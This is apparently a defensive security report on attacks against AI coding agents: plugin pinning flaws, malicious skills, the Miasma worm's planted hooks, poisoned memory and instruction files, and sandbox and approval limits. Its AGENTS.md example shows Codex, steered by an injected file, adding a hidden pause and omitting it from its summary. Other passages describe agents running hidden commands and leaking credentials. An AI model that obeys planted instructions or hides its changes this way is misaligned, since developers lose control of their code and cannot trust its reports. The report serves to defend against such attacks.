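The missing check comes after step 3, when the agent should compare the active Git commit with the pinned one and refuse to load the plugin if they differ. Gemini CLI fetched the commit differently, but an ambiguous name could still make it fetch the wrong one, and it also omitted this check.

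The victim didn't need to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved the pin to a newer commit, the agent repeated these steps on plugins people had already installed. The reviewers would have seen nothing wrong, because the commit they read was harmless.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic added a fix | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
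| Codex | OpenAI added a fix | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its site blocks branch names that look like commit identifiers | No fix when AIR published in September |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity | Google plans no fix |

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Claude Code had passed version 2.1.300 by late October, so any copy that updates itself should have the fix by now. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reported on 6 October that some of the four agents were still unfixed, so companies that use Copilot should assume they are vulnerable until Microsoft announces a fix.

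GitHub's reply to AIR is partly right. An attacker can't create the misleading branch on GitHub, so a Copilot user whose plugins all come from there is safe from this version of the attack. The researchers object that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Bitbucket and companies' own Git servers allow such branch names. Google's advice to move to Antigravity has a drawback. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity doesn't use the pinning system that the attack relies on. A user who moves there avoids the flaw but can't use that system to hold a plugin to a reviewed version.

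The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository, which AIR argues is easy to get. One way is to publish a useful plugin and turn it malicious later. AIR had earlier built a plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. The other way is to take over a repository that people already trust. In research it calls SkillJacking, AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, and estimated that they reached 134,000 agents. These figures measure how far a malicious change could spread, not how many machines lost data. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says protected its customers from Plugin4Shell.

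### Skills that carry malicious commands

A plugin can do harm without malicious code, because many plugins contain skills, and the agent treats the instructions in them as guidance. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, notes that common code scanners look for flaws in source code and miss instructions written as prose. It cites a report that security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills in February 2026.

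Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, measured how often agents carry out commands that an attacker has hidden in a skill. They started with 471 real shell commands covering 11 attack tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. Six language models each wrote a harmless-looking skill around every command, producing 2,826 skills. The researchers completed 5,629 runs of these skills on two agents.

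Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) gives the study's success rates by agent.

| Agent | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 95.5–96.1% |
| Qwen Code | 71.6–74.0% |

The agent explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99% of runs, or about 112. Spotting the danger therefore can't be the main reason for the lower rate of Alibaba's Qwen Code. Some of its failures may have been ordinary mistakes in carrying out the task.

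These rates measure how likely an attack is to work once the agent has loaded the skill, not the chance that a marketplace would reject the skill or that a developer would never install it. The study covered neither Claude Code nor Codex, and Google has since retired Gemini CLI. All the attacks were shell commands, so the study didn't test skills that get an agent to misuse a service it is allowed to use, such as the company's GitHub connector. The 2,826 skills contain only 471 distinct commands, each in six versions. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to rely on the model to reject a malicious skill.

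SkillGate checks each skill before it reaches the agent and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Such a check is useful because, according to Red Hat, malicious instructions in an otherwise legitimate skill are the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. However, a classifier can block safe skills or miss malicious ones, and an attacker can test a skill against it before publishing.

The day after Yang and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cursor's developer Anysphere and the hosting company Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0. Vaughan describes it as a vendor-neutral specification for packaging skills and MCP server settings into plugin directories. A common format lets a company review one package and use it in several agents, but it also lets an attacker write one malicious package for all of them. Whatever a packaging standard requires,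 each agent still has to check the files it received, the step that failed in Plugin4Shell.

### Signatures and hashes

A signature from the publisher would probably have stopped the October extension if the editor had checked it. Anthropic didn't make the altered versions and says nobody breached its systems, so the attackers presumably didn't have its signing key. A signature from the marketplace would have helped much less, because it only shows that a file came from that marketplace, and this one did.

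Signing doesn't help when a malicious release comes from the publisher's own account or build machines. In May 2026, a verified publisher's release of Nx Console, another editor extension, turned out to be malicious. TeamPCP's altered packages passed trust checks for a similar reason. Publishing tokens are not hard to find. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) reports that developers accidentally exposed some in public repositories, and confirms that a small number of these could have let someone publish or modify extensions.

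Comparing hashes after installation works even if the agent fetched the wrong code. samy-blog, a developer's blog, describes Seal, a tool that records the hash of every file in a plugin after someone reviews it. Before the agent loads the plugin, Seal computes the hashes again and flags or blocks the plugin if anyone has changed, added or removed a file. This would have caught Plugin4Shell, because the files from the misleading branch would not match those the reviewer had read.

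Seal keeps its list in the project's repository, where colleagues can review changes. A coding agent can usually edit that repository, so a steered agent might update the list to match the altered plugin. The company should store the approved hashes where the agent can't write, or require a person to approve any change to them.

Each legitimate update also changes the hashes, so someone has to decide whether to accept the new ones. This is feasible for a short skill but hard for a large extension. The Claude Code extension is a minified bundle, with its code compressed into a form people can barely read, and the attackers' addition was a small part of it. An easier check is to compare the copy from one marketplace with the copy the publisher distributes elsewhere. A mismatch with Anthropic's own release, or the absence of any such release, would have been reason enough to block the October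 extension.

### Allowlists and private marketplaces

An allowlist names the extensions and plugins that employees may install and blocks everything else. The security company UVCyber (2026) recommends using one and turning off recommendations from unvetted marketplaces. An allowlist would have blocked the fake Solidity extension and any extensions published under the unclaimed names that Koi found. It would also block the packages that an agent picks up from a stranger's website, if the company applies the same rule to package registries.

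An allowlist of only names would have let the October extension through, since any company whose developers use Claude Code in Cursor would have approved Anthropic's extension. A list of names and versions is safer, because the altered code would have passed only if Cursor had offered it under a version number the company had already approved. A list of hashes would block the altered code even then, but it needs a new entry for each release.

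A company can run a private marketplace by copying approved plugin versions to its own server and letting its devices install only from there. Employees then get only the updates the company has chosen, so a tampered release in a public marketplace doesn't reach them automatically. Copying the files also defends against Plugin4Shell, because the attacker no longer controls the repository that the agent fetches from. A private marketplace that only links to outside repositories doesn't provide this defense. AIR stresses that no marketplace can guarantee protection by itself, because the agent does the checking.

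The company also has to review each version, which the public marketplace used to do, and a rushed reviewer could give malicious code the company's endorsement. The private marketplace becomes a valuable target because an attacker who gets in can reach every device that trusts it. Agents that install from it should not have permission to publish to it.

### How long to delay updates

Delaying updates gives other people time to find a bad release. The October extension was available for about 11 hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. The delay has to cover first installations too, because a new employee who set up a laptop that morning would otherwise have received the bad release.

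Delaying updates also delays security fixes. On 13 June 2025, Anthropic released a fix for a flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions that let an attacker read files on the developer's computer and, in limited situations, run code. GitLab lists the fix, which Anthropic delivered mostly by automatic update. A company that held back updates for a month would have left its developers exposed for a month longer.

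A common compromise is to delay ordinary updates and install security fixes at once. This works only if the vendor says which updates contain security fixes. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a flaw that let a malicious MCP server run code on a Windows computer while the agent was logging in to the server. Pillar Security, which reported the flaw, rated it 9.8 out of 10. OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, and fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 without a security notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports that vulnerability scanners therefore wouldn't flag the old versions. Pillar published the details on 19 October.

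The two 2026 cases give a rough idea of what different delays would have cost.

| Delay | October extension | OpenCode fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exposed for about 11 hours | Installed 21 days before the flaw became public |
| 1 day | Avoided | Installed 20 days before |
| 7 days | Avoided | Installed 14 days before |
| 30 days | Avoided | Installed 9 days after |

On these figures, a delay of between one day and a week avoids the bad release and has little downside. But the second column makes long delays look safer than they are, because OpenCode's code is public and an attacker who compared the old and new versions could have found the flaw on the first day. Two cases are also weak evidence for a rule. Some malicious releases stay unnoticed for longer than 11 hours, and an attacker can wait months before turning a plugin malicious.

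A delay of about a day seems a reasonable default for extensions and plugins, with an option for an administrator to release urgent fixes immediately. A company might choose a longer delay for a plugin that only formats code than for the harness, which benefits more from prompt fixes because it handles untrusted text and network connections. Before 19 October, an administrator who managed OpenCode on Windows and relied on security notices would have had no reason to bypass the delay.

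## Protecting the agent's instructions, memory and settings

A company can check a plugin against an approved hash because the plugin's files should not change between updates. But agent state changes as the example agent adds notes to its memory file, colleagues edit the project's instructions, and the harness saves the developer's choices in a settings file. A changed hash is therefore normal for these files, so someone has to judge whether the change is harmful.

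### Why a text file can work like code

Hooks are set up in a few lines of a settings file. The harness runs their commands without going through the model, so anyone who can write to that file can run programs as the developer.

Instructions and memories affect the agent by influencing the model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that writing to one of these files amounts to scheduling a future read, because the harness loads them in each new session. If a malicious web page gets a line into the memory file today, that line can affect a command the agent chooses next week.

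Having the harness always load a project's policy file makes a big difference, because the agent then doesn't have to decide to open it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

However, the model doesn't always follow the instructions it reads. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites a test in which agents complied with a project's rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when a program outside the model checked them. A prompt rule such as "never open the cloud key file" is a weak defence. An attacker who plants an instruction can tolerate a similar failure rate, because the harness loads the instruction again in every session.

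### What the state contains and who writes it

An agent's state includes its project rules and saved notes. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) also counts the agent's persona, its assumptions about its user, its session logs, and the schedules for tasks it starts by itself.

For Claude Code, Anthropic documents several settings files with different authors.

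| State | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|
| Project instructions (CLAUDE.md) | The team, through the code repository |
| Memory file | The agent |
| Shared project settings | The team, through the code repository |
| Local project settings | The developer, and Claude Code when the developer gives a standing approval |
| User settings | The developer, and Claude Code when the developer changes an option |
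| Claude Code's own record of MCP servers and trusted folders | Claude Code |
| Managed settings | The employer |

Any program running under the developer's account can usually write to every file in this table except the employer's. When its settings files change, Claude Code applies most edits, including new hooks, to sessions already running. If Git isn't tracking the local project file, Claude Code applies the standing approvals in it without asking whether the developer trusts the folder. A malicious program on the laptop could therefore approve commands in advance by editing that file.

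Strangers also write some of the instructions and settings that agents use. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that developers often download ready-made rule files from public sites. Developers also get any agent settings included in the repositories they clone. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a Red Hat study, examined 2,660 public repositories that contained agent setups. In 409 of them (15.4%), the files started an MCP server without specifying its version or approved a broad class of commands in advance. One such approval lets the agent run any Python program without asking.

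These are risky choices, not attacks, and Kapner and colleagues did not measure what happened when people used the files. They also searched for repositories that advertise agent tools, so the rate among ordinary projects could be quite different.

### Miasma

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread by planting agent settings in other people's repositories. It is a variant of a worm whose code TeamPCP had released publicly in mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. Anyone could use that code, so its reuse doesn't show who ran Miasma.

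SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* analyses a wave on 3 June, when the worm pushed the same commit to five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds. The commit message described a routine dependency update, but the commit instead added a 4.3-megabyte script and five ways to start it.

| Tool | What the commit added | When the script runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook | A session starts in the project |
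| Gemini CLI | A hook | A session starts in the project |
| Cursor | A rule that presents the script as required project setup | The agent follows the rule |
| VS Code | An automatic task | Someone opens the folder |
| npm | A new test command | Someone runs the tests |

Only the Cursor rule depends on a model following it. On the example laptop, an agent asked to fix failing tests would probably start the script itself by running the test command.

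The script decrypts and runs a program that collects cloud, npm and GitHub credentials. It uploads them to public GitHub repositories that the attackers created, then uses the stolen GitHub tokens to push itself into other repositories. SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 repositories with the planted hooks. The true number is probably higher, because GitHub's search covers only the default branches it has indexed.

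On 5 June someone pushed a similar commit to a Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), a report from the security company StepSecurity, found that this person had backdated the commit to March 2020 and described it as a source code change, although it changed no source files. The commit also carried a tag that stops GitHub from running automated tests. Later that day, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. One of them held the tool that many companies use to deploy code to Microsoft's cloud, so their deployments stopped working.

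The 73 Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled may not all have been infected. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security post about a later version of the worm, says the campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories. Kurmi documents the malicious commit in only one, and SafeDep's search found the hooks in that repository and one other on the list of disabled repositories. GitHub may have disabled many of the rest as a precaution. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which first listed the repositories, was more careful and said only that "signs point to Miasma".

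The attackers appear to have reused the Microsoft contributor's account with which they published three malicious versions of a Python package on 19 May. Kurmi gives three possible explanations: the stolen credentials were never fully replaced, the worm infected the contributor again, or the attackers used someone else's token and forged the contributor's name. If the first is right, fully revoking the credentials in May would have prevented the June commit.

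SafeDep writes that opening an infected project was enough to run the script, though an up-to-date copy of Claude Code may have given the developer one chance to refuse. Li et al. describe an earlier flaw that let a repository's hooks run before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has fixed it, and some repository settings now take effect only after the developer agrees to trust the folder. But a developer who has just cloned a project to work on it will probably agree, and one who trusted the folder months ago may not be asked again when an update adds malicious files.

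The infection can also remain after the cloned project is deleted. Tenable, another security company, reports that the worm searches the developer's home folder for agent settings files and plants hooks there. According to Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools*, these hooks survive reinstalling the agent because the settings file stays in place. The worm also encodes its program differently each time it writes a copy to disk, so a scanner that looks for a known hash will miss it.

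Requiring a review before anyone can change a repository's main branch would block direct pushes like these, provided the stolen token can't be used to change that rule. The reviewer has to read the settings folders as well as the code, and SafeDep notes that most review processes ignore those folders. A developer who opened an infected copy should assume that the thieves have every credential accessible from the laptop, and check the settings in the home folder before starting an agent again.

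### A dependency that rewrote AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md is a file of project instructions that Codex and several other agents load, much like CLAUDE.md. A malicious program can write to it while the agent is working. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers did this with a small Go program.

1. The testers wrote a harmless-looking library and made the program depend on it.
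2. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". Codex started the task in an isolated environment, where the agent had no internet access.
3. During the build, the library looked for an environment variable that exists in Codex's environment. It found the variable and wrote a new AGENTS.md. On an ordinary computer it would have done nothing.
4. The new file instructed Codex to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute pause to the program, and leave the pause out of its summaries.
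5. Codex added the pause, along with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it. The summary of the resulting pull request left it out.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that it does not significantly increase the risk beyond what a compromised dependency already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the library could already run its own code and could have inserted the pause directly.

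OpenAI's argument is strongest for a temporary environment like the one in the test, which held only one task. On a laptop, an altered AGENTS.md could keep steering the agent after the developer had removed the library. A malicious library could also leave a start-up program behind, as the October extension did, but security software is more likely to notice a new start-up program than an edited text file. The agent can also reach things the library can't, such as services behind a credential broker.

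The demonstration would have been easy to catch because the pause was visible in the code and the program still printed the old greeting. It shows that a dependency can redirect an agent, but NVIDIA doesn't report how often the attack worked.

### Identical writes

A program outside the agent that rewrites AGENTS.md may be detectable because it isn't the program that normally edits the file. Chen and colleagues studied a case that is harder to detect, in which the agent makes the malicious change itself.

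The study assumes that the attacker can't log in to the computer but can put text where the agent will read it, such as a web page or a message. It also assumes that this text has already taken control of the agent, which then uses its ordinary permissions against its own state. The operating system, the monitoring software and the backup system remain trustworthy and run under a separate account. The study doesn't cover supply-chain attacks such as Miasma.

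Suppose the example agent adds a line to its memory file saying that the tests need a newer database. In another session, hidden text leads it to add a line saying that test logs should go to a stranger's server. Both lines have the same number of bytes, and the same account appends them to the same file.

A security control may decide whether to allow a write based only on details such as the account, the file, the type of operation and the size. If an attacker's write matches a legitimate one in all the details the control receives, the control has to allow both or block both.

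This limits particular controls, but an operating system may still be able to tell the two apart. If a control also takes the new text or the agent's current task as input, π(a) and π(b) may differ. The argument also doesn't cover an attack that no legitimate update resembles, such as deleting the agent's whole persona file.

### How the researchers tested this

Chen and colleagues built a small agent that stores its state in the same kinds of files as OpenClaw and ran it on Linux. The agent did coding, research, system administration and general office tasks. The researchers recorded 176 harmless runs to train the detectors and held back another 60 to measure false alarms. The agent changed its own state in 32 of those 60 runs.

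They then collected 55 attack runs. In 35, a poisoned message, file or tool result led the agent to save malicious content. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the attack directly under the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or making it unreadable. They kept only runs in which the attack succeeded, so the study doesn't estimate how often hidden text takes over an agent.

### Blocking changes

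Chen and colleagues tested how well five Linux controls each protected the memory file, MEMORY.md, against six kinds of change: overwriting the file, appending to it, emptying it, replacing it by renaming another file, deleting it, and resetting its permissions before writing.

| Control | Changes it blocked | Changes that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | Overwrite, append, empty | Replace, delete, reset permissions |
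| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Overwrite, append, empty, reset permissions | Replace, delete |
| Immutable flag on the file | All six | None |
| AppArmor (per-program access rules) | All six | None |
| Landlock (limits a program places on itself) | All six | None |

Making a file read-only does not prevent its replacement, because Linux checks the permissions on the folder, not the file, when someone tries to replace or delete it. An agent that can write to the folder can therefore swap in a new MEMORY.md without writing to the old one.

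The immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock closed every route, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. The argument about identical writes predicts this, since the controls received the same information about the approved update as about the writes they were meant to stop. Blocking all writes suits state that the agent never needs to change, such as hooks, but not a memory file. The prevention tests covered only MEMORY.md, so a setup with other files or folder permissions might have other gaps.

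### Detecting changes

The researchers also tested nine detectors, of which these six show the range of results.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Rules about changes to state files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
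| UNICORN | Graph of programs and the files they use | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistics for each type of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART (a decision tree) | Size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised false alarms on all 32 harmless runs in which the agent had changed its state, and on none of the other 28. An AIDE alert therefore means only that the state changed, which happens in ordinary work.

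CART, which learns a series of yes-or-no rules from examples, raised far fewer false alarms than AIDE. But it could classify only 23 of the 55 attacks, because it works only when the system can measure the size of a write. It caught 15 of those 23, which is 27% of all 55 attacks. If 1,000 harmless sessions a day resembled the test runs, AIDE would raise about 530 false alarms and CART about 50. The 60 harmless runs came from only 20 tasks, so these false alarm rates are imprecise. Chen and colleagues put CART's rate between 0 and 13.3%.

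An attacker who knew about a size-based detector could also make an edit of ordinary size. Changing one digit in a settings file may be enough, and the study's attack catalogue includes edits of four bytes or fewer.

In 21 attack runs and 21 matching harmless runs, the researchers could always use system records to identify the changed file and trace the write to the agent. The records didn't distinguish attacks from normal work, but they would help an investigator who already suspects a particular change.

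### Restoring an earlier version

The researchers backed up the agent's state under either the agent's own account or a protected one. Both kinds of backup restored the state after an ordinary attack, but only the protected copies survived when the attacker also told the agent to destroy the backups. In a further test, protected backups restored the original files exactly after all eight attacks.

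Anthropic documents that Claude Code keeps the five most recent copies of its own record file in the user's home folder. These copies help if the file is corrupted by accident, but a steered agent that can write to that folder could delete them.

Someone also has to choose which backup to restore. The newest copy may already contain the attacker's line, while an older one lacks whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. The study avoided this problem by restoring to a point the researchers already knew was clean. A company would have to work out when the corruption began, perhaps weeks after it happened.

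### A separate approval step

Chen and colleagues conclude that permission to write files shouldn't be enough to let an agent change state, and that such changes should require a separate security decision. They suggest having a trusted program handle updates, limiting updates to a set period, or setting different permissions for different kinds of state. They didn't build any of these.

Other researchers have designed parts of such a system. Under the design in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a model can propose a memory but can't approve it, and the agent can't write to its core settings at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes quarantining new records until they pass a check and keeping the old versions. *Beyond Memory* (2026) adds that a proposal must not be able to authorise itself. Otherwise, an agent could propose a memory stating that it may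 approve its own memories.

On the example laptop, a system that combined these ideas would handle the agent's note about the database as follows.

1. The approved state belongs to a separate account. The agent can read it but not change it.
2. The agent submits the note as a proposal, which the harness doesn't load.
3. An update program checks the proposal against fixed rules. It rejects commands, permissions and hooks, and passes a plain fact about the project to the next step.
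4. For lasting memory, the program shows the developer the exact change and what outside content the agent read in that session.
5. If the developer approves, the program saves a new version and keeps the old one where the agent can't delete it.
6. The harness loads the approved version in the next session.

This lets the control take into account the proposed text, its origin and a person's decision, which file permissions can't do. Teams already have a similar control for CLAUDE.md and shared settings if a person must review every change to the repository and the agent can't approve its own changes. The memory file and the settings in the home folder usually get no such review.

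The number of approvals would depend on the work. In the study's harmless runs, coding sessions changed an average of 0.15 pieces of state and system administration sessions 2.09. Someone who ran ten sessions a day would get one or two requests if the sessions were all coding and about 20 if they were all system administration. At 20 a day, people might start approving without reading, as they do with Keychain prompts. Letting the program accept low-risk entries without asking, such as session logs that the harness doesn't load automatically, would reduce the number.

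The complete design is untested. The closest experiment is in *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from 360 AI Security Lab in Beijing. Before each request, its system computes a hash of the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, conversation history and protected notes. It compares the hash with a record on separate protected servers and stops if they differ. A person who edits an instruction file must approve that exact change before the agent will accept it.

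The researchers added ElephantAgent to DeepSeek's coding agent and tried two attacks ten times each. In one, an MCP server changed a tool's description after the user had approved it, adding hidden instructions to send the server a confidential internal note. In the other, an attacker restored an old instruction file that still allowed the agent to send confidential code to an outside reviewer. The unmodified agent leaked the note in five of ten trials and the code in all ten. With ElephantAgent, it leaked neither. The agent also leaked the code when protected by any of five other defences. One of these pinned the tool descriptions, but the attacker restored the old pins along with the old file. ElephantAgent's checks made coding tasks 2% to 7% slower.

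ElephantAgent would probably have caught the library that rewrote AGENTS.md. It would help less against a project that already contained malicious instructions when the developer first opened it, because the developer approves the initial state and would have to notice the instructions.

It also accepts what the agent writes during a normal task, including content from a prompt injection. In ten trials, an injected notice entered the saved state every time. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the history and correctly identified the step where the notice had entered, and the system restored the version before it. Restoring that version discards any legitimate changes made since. The sessions had only five recorded steps and GPT-6 Astra was already looking for injected instructions, so finding one among months of notes would be harder.

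These results support keeping protected versions and requiring approval for edits made outside the agent. They don't show whether a person or a program can reliably reject a harmful memory that the agent itself proposes, which looks the same as a legitimate one.

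## Confining the agent on the device

Protecting the agent's memory limits an attack's effect on later sessions, but a steered agent can still do a lot of damage in the current one. On the example laptop, it can open the cloud key file and send the contents to any address the laptop can reach. A company can have a person or a model check each command before it runs, or have the operating system limit what the command can access while it runs.

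### Why approval is a weak boundary

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code usually asked the developer before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

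Developers on their own laptops may be more careful than the testers, who worked in a practice environment and had less to lose. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval.

Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both reviewers would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. After improvements, the reviewer still missed 7% of them. At that rate, if the misses were independent, an attacker who steered agents in ten separate sessions would get at least one harmful action through about half the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute showed in July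 2026 that hidden text could make Claude Code and Codex automatically approve and run malicious code.

Approval also happens before a command runs, so it can't control everything the command does. A request to run the test suite looks the same whether or not one of the tests reads the cloud key. Written rules can also miss commands they were meant to block. Anthropic warns that a rule against the download program curl doesn't match when the agent calls curl by its full path or through another shell. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a command starts another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does. Operating system limits apply to every process, however it started.

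### File and network limits

A file limit lists the folders that a process may read or write, and the operating system checks it each time the process opens a file. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and any programs they start have the same limits. A malicious test script run there therefore could not add a start-up entry or an SSH key like those the October extension planted.

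By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files, and has no built-in list of credentials to block. On the example laptop, the test suite could open the cloud key file until someone blocked that file in the settings.

File limits cause trouble for tools that need to write outside the allowed folders, such as those that manage cloud servers, because someone has to approve each extra folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless the company has turned this option off. Auto mode or the developer then decides whether to allow it.

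Without a network limit, a program that has read a secret can send it anywhere. Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct connection and sends their traffic through a proxy, which checks each host name against an approved list that starts empty. Programs that ignore the proxy, including most database clients, can't connect even to approved hosts. Codex is stricter by default and runs with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*. On servers, a company may filter by network address instead, but Maiti notes that the addresses of large hosting services keep changing, so the list needs regular updates.

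The proxy normally can't see inside an encrypted connection and relies on the host name that the program gives it. Domain fronting exploits this: a program names an approved host when it connects, then asks for a different site run by the same hosting service. A company can prevent this by using its own proxy that decrypts the traffic. Programs can also hide data in the domain names they look up, so NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. A program can still send data out through an approved host such as github.com, as it can with a broker that checks only the host.

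### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

If the agent runs under its own account, the operating system applies that account's file permissions instead of the developer's, and the system logs show which actions the agent took. On Windows, Codex creates accounts called CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline and uses firewall rules to control their network access, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI recommends this mode over its fallback, which runs commands under the developer's account with reduced rights.

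Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview in which each agent gets its own account and works in a separate session with its own desktop. The agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. This limit would keep it away from a cloud key in a hidden folder, but office workers keep much of their confidential work in Documents and Downloads. The agent can also open any folder that every user of the computer can open, so a company has to check those permissions first.

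A container gives a program its own view of the file system, with only the folders that someone has put there, so the cloud key file is absent. But a container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, and a kernel flaw may let a program escape. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in the container software Docker over ten years, five with severity scores above 9 out of 10. It counts one in gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests instead of passing them to the real kernel. gVisor is newer and has far fewer users, so the counts probably exaggerate the difference in security.

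gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40%, according to Maiti. He considers this acceptable for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. A coding agent that compiles a large project might be slowed more. No container protects the folders that a company shares with it, and a container that can reach Docker's control socket can take over the host.

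A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that compromises that kernel must still break through the software separating the virtual machine from the host computer. Anthropic describes this as the strongest separation. However, a virtual machine needs its own copy of the developer's tools, and Lu and colleagues point out that an agent inside one can't easily do work that involves the host computer. Data inside the virtual machine can still leak to an approved server. The company's settings may not apply there either. Anthropic warns that the device's managed settings aren't present when Cowork, an agent in Claude's desktop application, runs entirely in a virtual machine.

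### Programs that the harness starts

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file and web tools follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

A malicious MCP server, like the one in CrowdStrike's staged plugin attack, could therefore read the cloud key file even with the sandbox on. A legitimate server that reads files on request can also be a problem, because a steered agent can use it to read a file that a sandboxed command can't open.

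To cover these programs, a company has to put the whole harness inside a boundary. Anthropic suggests a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime, which is a separate program that applies the same kind of limits to an entire process. The runtime is still a research preview and needs careful setup. Claude Code must be able to write to its own settings folder, so the company has to block writes to the sensitive files in it. Otherwise, a session could add a hook that runs without any sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code normally. On Linux, the runtime sets its list of protected files at startup, so it doesn't cover repositories that the agent downloads later.

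Commands run by the harness are inside the same boundary as the harness, so they might still read the harness's login. To prevent this, the company can keep the command sandbox on inside the boundary and block access to the login file. In an ordinary container, the sandbox may have to run in a weaker form that lets commands see information about other processes.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

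In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, listed three controls it considers mandatory for coding agents and six it recommends.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known hosts | Required | Stops an attacker from taking data or controlling the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Required | Programs run some of those files automatically, which can let an attacker stay or escape |
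| Block writes to agent settings and extensions everywhere | Required | Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine and find secrets |
| Confine the editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks, MCP start-up scripts and skills |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limits the damage from a kernel flaw |
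| Ask again for each exception | Recommended | One approval shouldn't cover later actions |
| Keep secrets outside and add them when needed | Recommended | The agent can't leak a secret it doesn't have |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Old code and secrets build up |

Blocking reads should probably be required too. NVIDIA's order makes sense if the network limit stops stolen data from reaching an attacker, but a coding agent usually has to reach at least one host where an attacker could also have an account.

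NVIDIA recommends that a company start with a list of forbidden files that no developer can override. The agent can then work freely in the project folder, apart from its settings, and use a few approved resources outside it. Everything else needs a person's approval. Having fewer requests to review should help, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even before fatigue set in. Approval is therefore a poor safeguard for the most sensitive files, and NVIDIA is right to block them outright.

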